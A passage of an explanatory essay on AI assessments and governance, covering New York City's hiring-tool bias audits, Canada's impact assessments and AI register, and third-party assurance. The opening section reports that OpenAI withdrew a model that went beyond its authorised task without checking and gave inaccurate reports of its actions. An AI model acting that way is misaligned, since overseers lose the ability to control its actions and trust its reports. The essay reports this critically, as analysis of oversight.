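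The concerns were about alignment, which broadly means whether a model does what people intend. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One concerned whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other how it reported its actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking for directions.

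The two faults are worse together. People can correct an agent that exceeds its task if it reports honestly what it did, but a false report may keep them from learning that anything needs correcting. The council would have a similar problem if its assistant cancelled the wrong appointment and then told the resident that nothing had changed.

A model kept from the public still carries some risk, because staff can use it inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wanted internal development to be safe too. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that could block that earlier model before internal use. A council should likewise decide whether officers may use an assistant that it has refused to offer to residents.

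Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The case supports both points. OpenAI cancelled a planned launch because of test results, which shows that it can withhold a model. But it also built and tested the model, set the standard for release and judged the results. Worse results than a predecessor's are a reason for concern, but they don't show how much deception is acceptable. A later model could deceive people less often than the same predecessor and still do so too often. To judge OpenAI's standard, an outside reviewer would need the test scores, the limits and the date on which the company set those limits.

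## What assessments add to ethical guidelines in practice, and what they miss

The council in the example assesses its assistant carefully because it wants to know the risks, but laws that require assessments also cover organisations that would rather not know. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, showing developers a code of ethics had no detectable effect on their choices, which raises the question of whether compulsory assessments have more effect.

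### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

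The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

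Few employers have published anything under New York City's AI hiring law. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't measure lawbreaking, because the law doesn't cover every use of a hiring tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the real choice publishes nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that ignores the law.

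Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, which they believe were all the public ones. The reports covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Just over half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

The better results are hard to trust. Some audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company may rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own hiring data.

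Missing data cause a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects half of the men and 90 of 200 women, giving a ratio of 0.9, but 60 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 90 ÷ 260 and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If it selected all 60, the ratio would be 1.15. Calculating this way, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

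For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. For instance, a tool might score 500 men and 500 women and place 250 of each above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

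Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper summarises a December 2025 review of the law's first two years by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor. The city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (17 November 2026) says the department now has more money, more staff and a new analytics division, and counts algorithmic decision-making among its priorities.

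*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city had also only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on government use of AI.

None of this research measured whether hiring became fairer. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits over time, but found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

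### Canada's published assessments

Under 2023 amendments, Canadian departments must publish the result of their compulsory scored questionnaire before launching a system, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). For systems in the two highest tiers, a human must also make the final decision.

The number of assessments has grown slowly. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* found two in the early years of the rules. The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later counted 18 published assessments.

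In November 2025 the government released a register of more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing which of these systems need an assessment and which have one. Dividing the 18 assessments by the 400 systems would not give that rate, partly because the assessment count is older than the register. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) also explains that the register includes early research and systems still in development, and many of the finished ones make no decisions about anyone. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggested that the register should link to each assessment or at least record whether one exists. *Bureaucratic Silences*, by Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), lists the published register's fields, and neither a link nor such a record is among them.

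Departments' own accounts are more favourable. In the Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, the immigration department reported a perfect score for compliance and more published assessments than any other department. The score shows that the department followed the procedure, but not that the assessments improved decisions about visas. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, an official who helps departments with the questionnaire says that the assessments have improved over five years but still vary in quality. Departments that consult the official's team tend to produce better ones, but consultation is optional.

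### Early testing of a third-party method

New York's audits examine a tool's results, and Canada's questionnaire relies on the project team's own answers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose having outsiders examine both the results and the way an organisation produced them. The assessor does the following:

1. Identifies the people responsible at each stage, from the leaders who proposed the system to its users and those it affects.
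2. Interviews them and collects data, code and documents.
3. Grades each stage on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome.
4. Writes a report with an overall grade and recommendations.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. A large private firm had used the first to label business documents but had already withdrawn it. The second, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They also presented the method to six experts in ten minutes and asked for their views.

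The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would miss. Leaders at the firm had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member wanted to know what the tool did for people afterwards but had no way to find out.

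This is evidence that the method can find problems, but not that organisations fix them. The researchers tested their own method, did not interview anyone seeking housing help, and collected no data on how well either model performed. They therefore tested the method's process half much more thoroughly than its outcome half. They call their findings exploratory and say a proper test of effectiveness would follow systems over several years and compare teams that do and do not use the method. Few rival methods have even this much support. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI had no evidence of being usable or effective.

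### Whether assessment applies ethics or replaces it

Jedličková (2024), in *Ethical considerations in Risk management of autonomous and intelligent systems*, treats risk management as a way to put ethical principles into practice. She draws on IEEE 7000, an engineering standard under which a team asks the people affected which values a design could harm. For each value, the team estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, chooses controls, and tests whether they work. The council did much the same when it turned "reliable" into a limit on wrong refusals. The best objection is that some values lose their meaning when turned into measurable requirements, as the council found when it tried to measure dignity by how quickly officers rang back.

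Orwat and colleagues hold that principles must rule out certain uses whatever their risk score, because fundamental rights are boundaries that cannot be traded off. The EU's AI Act partly follows this view by banning some practices outright. Microsoft's December policy paper *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) asks whether governments should also place the most dangerous AI capabilities off-limits. But someone still has to find out whether a system crosses the boundary. Amsterdam's developers left nationality out of their welfare model, and it took measurement to show that the model still treated people differently by nationality. An organisation can therefore check the prohibitions first and then assess whatever remains. The Ethics Advice Mechanism also combines the two, calling for a proportionate, risk-based approach that always safeguards fundamental rights.

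Das and colleagues argue that Canada's register of AI systems risks becoming "a performative compliance exercise". They coded all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, mostly described in terms of efficiency. The entries contained little about the staff who interpret the outputs, their training or the uncertainty they have to manage. In their view, the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" when it should present decisions that people can contest. They studied descriptions of the systems, not the systems in use, so their findings don't show how officials behave.

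Their argument also applies to risk scores. The council's register entry gives the number of residents who may receive a wrong refusal, but does not address whether a machine should advise people about their rent at all. Once the entry exists, managers can seem to have already settled that question. In defence of scoring, the decision was no easier to contest before anyone wrote it down. The council never knew how often its officers wrongly turned people away, so residents had no figure to object to. But a published figure helps residents only if they can make somebody respond to it.

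Other critics say that assessment lets firms approve themselves. Jackson said this about OpenAI, and New York's law nearly confirms it, because employers decide whether the law covers them. Microsoft, itself a developer, accepts that some capabilities may become too consequential for private companies to control alone. The strongest reply is that the firm has to do most of the assessment because it knows the system and can still change the design. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues said that internal teams often understand the business and the system better than an outsider would. That is a good reason to have the firm run the tests, but not to let it decide which systems need testing or what counts as a pass.

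### What benefit recipients think

Managers might expect the people affected by an AI system to accept it if it does well in an assessment, makes no more mistakes than staff do and allows appeals. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports three surveys relevant to this expectation, with more than 3,200 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Participants chose whether human administrators or an AI system would handle a benefit claim. The administrators would take longer, for example eight weeks. The AI would decide faster but with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim. Many participants would accept slightly less accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than other participants.

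Half of the participants in the UK survey received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Many participants said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were equally fast and accurate. Telling some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

Survey respondents considered hypothetical decisions and appeals, and people who had won an appeal against a real system might think differently. People can also distrust a system that would serve them better, so their preferences don't determine what is right. Still, the results are evidence against the assumption that accuracy and a right of appeal are enough to make a system acceptable to the people who depend on it.

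The surveys also show a weakness in how organisations set limits. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Most of the council's elected members probably do not claim housing benefit, so they could vote in good faith for a limit they wrongly believe claimants would accept. The council should ask claimants directly, and keep an officer available to anyone who would rather not use the assistant. A right of appeal would not help the retired resident, who has no decision to appeal against.

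### What an assessment of one system cannot see

Some harms appear only when several systems are used together. Gerchick and colleagues cite scholars who object to auditing hiring tools in isolation, because an applicant may pass through several of them. An employer might use one tool to read CVs, another to score video interviews and a third to mark a test. If women have an impact ratio of 0.85 among the applicants who reach each stage, each tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8. But their ratio over the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61, which is below that threshold.

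An audit of a single employer's hiring tool also can't reveal the harm caused when many employers share that tool. If ten employers use different tools that each wrongly reject one suitable applicant in ten, and the tools make unrelated mistakes, almost no suitable applicant will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use the same tool with the same settings, one suitable applicant in ten will be rejected by all of them, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

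Neither guidelines nor assessments deal well with these combined effects, because both usually address the people responsible for one system. Finding such effects requires someone who can look across organisations, such as a regulator with a register of who uses which tool. Canada's register is a start, since it names the suppliers of government systems.

Slow social change is hard to test for. As the assistant answers more of the questions, the council's officers may forget the benefit rules, and in five years nobody may be able to catch its mistakes. The Ethics Advice Mechanism warns that individuals, organisations and whole societies are growing more dependent on AI. Guidelines cover such effects in general terms, as when the UK government's framework includes societal impact and environmental sustainability among its principles. But a principle doesn't make any officer responsible for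 watching for these changes. An assessment can do that within one organisation, for example by requiring a manager to test the officers' knowledge every year. It cannot show whether the country has come to rely on too few suppliers.

Assessments handle later uses best, provided someone reopens them. A witness told Canadian MPs, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that a system can seem fair during design and training and still cause problems once people use it. The witness called for monitoring and checks on past decisions alongside any assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, departments must review and update their published assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. These reviews catch changes that a department makes on purpose, but are less likely to catch residents starting to use a housing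 assistant for advice about debt. Guidelines apply to both uses, but nobody has a reason to reread them when a habit changes gradually.

### The case for outside assessors

An outsider can find what the responsible organisation has missed or prefers not to report, as New York's comptroller did. Jedličková considers internal audits less effective than external ones and recommends regular independent audits. The Ethics Advice Mechanism wants Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them.

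Microsoft proposes matching outside scrutiny to the risk. Developers would test their own models, qualified third parties would assess them independently, and governments would test for the most consequential risks. Government testing would be compulsory before the most advanced models are released. Microsoft argues that these models may have unfamiliar capabilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. For instance, testing whether a model can help with weapons may require secret information.

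Microsoft's proposal deserves some weight because the rules could restrict Microsoft itself. The company also has an interest in how governments design those rules. It wants governments to build on standards already emerging in the industry and involve industry experts from the start, but to keep authority over the requirements and the important decisions. Governments may have little choice but to involve these experts, since many of the people who understand the models work for the developers. But a company that helps design a test may steer it towards what its own products do well.

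Assessments take time and money, which is a serious objection to using them for ordinary systems. The housing pilot took between 7 and 14 hours of interviews, not counting analysis, and Kim and colleagues recommend repeating the process at several stages. One of their experts could not imagine any former employer volunteering for it. If an organisation can afford only one assessment, the researchers suggest holding it early, when a bad idea can still be abandoned cheaply. An early assessment would have helped the firm with the unwanted document tool, but it cannot check the performance of a system that does not exist yet.

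An assessor's access to the system matters as much as the assessor's independence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who sees only a table of selection rates cannot tell whether the table is complete. Kim and colleagues reserve their lowest overall grade for cases where the assessor did not get enough access to judge. Other assessors should do the same, because readers may otherwise assume that a report based on little evidence found no problems.

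Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too, since an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient with the client. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" various standards, even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. This does not prove bias, since employers may drop a tool that fails and not publish the audit. Research on assurance has similar financial ties. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the university centre that helped fund Kim and colleagues' work.

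Compulsory outside testing is easiest to justify where a failure could harm many people who never chose to use the system, as with the most advanced models. The law would have to guarantee testers access, set limits and stop developers from choosing their own testers. New York required independent auditors but set no pass mark and barely checked the results.

The council can get much of the benefit for less. Its retest produced 300 draft answers that someone did not qualify. A benefits specialist from another authority, chosen by the councillors rather than the project team, could mark all 300 again in about 30 hours, at six minutes each. The specialist should also read a sample of the other conversations, in case the software failed to recognise a refusal and never sent it to a caseworker.
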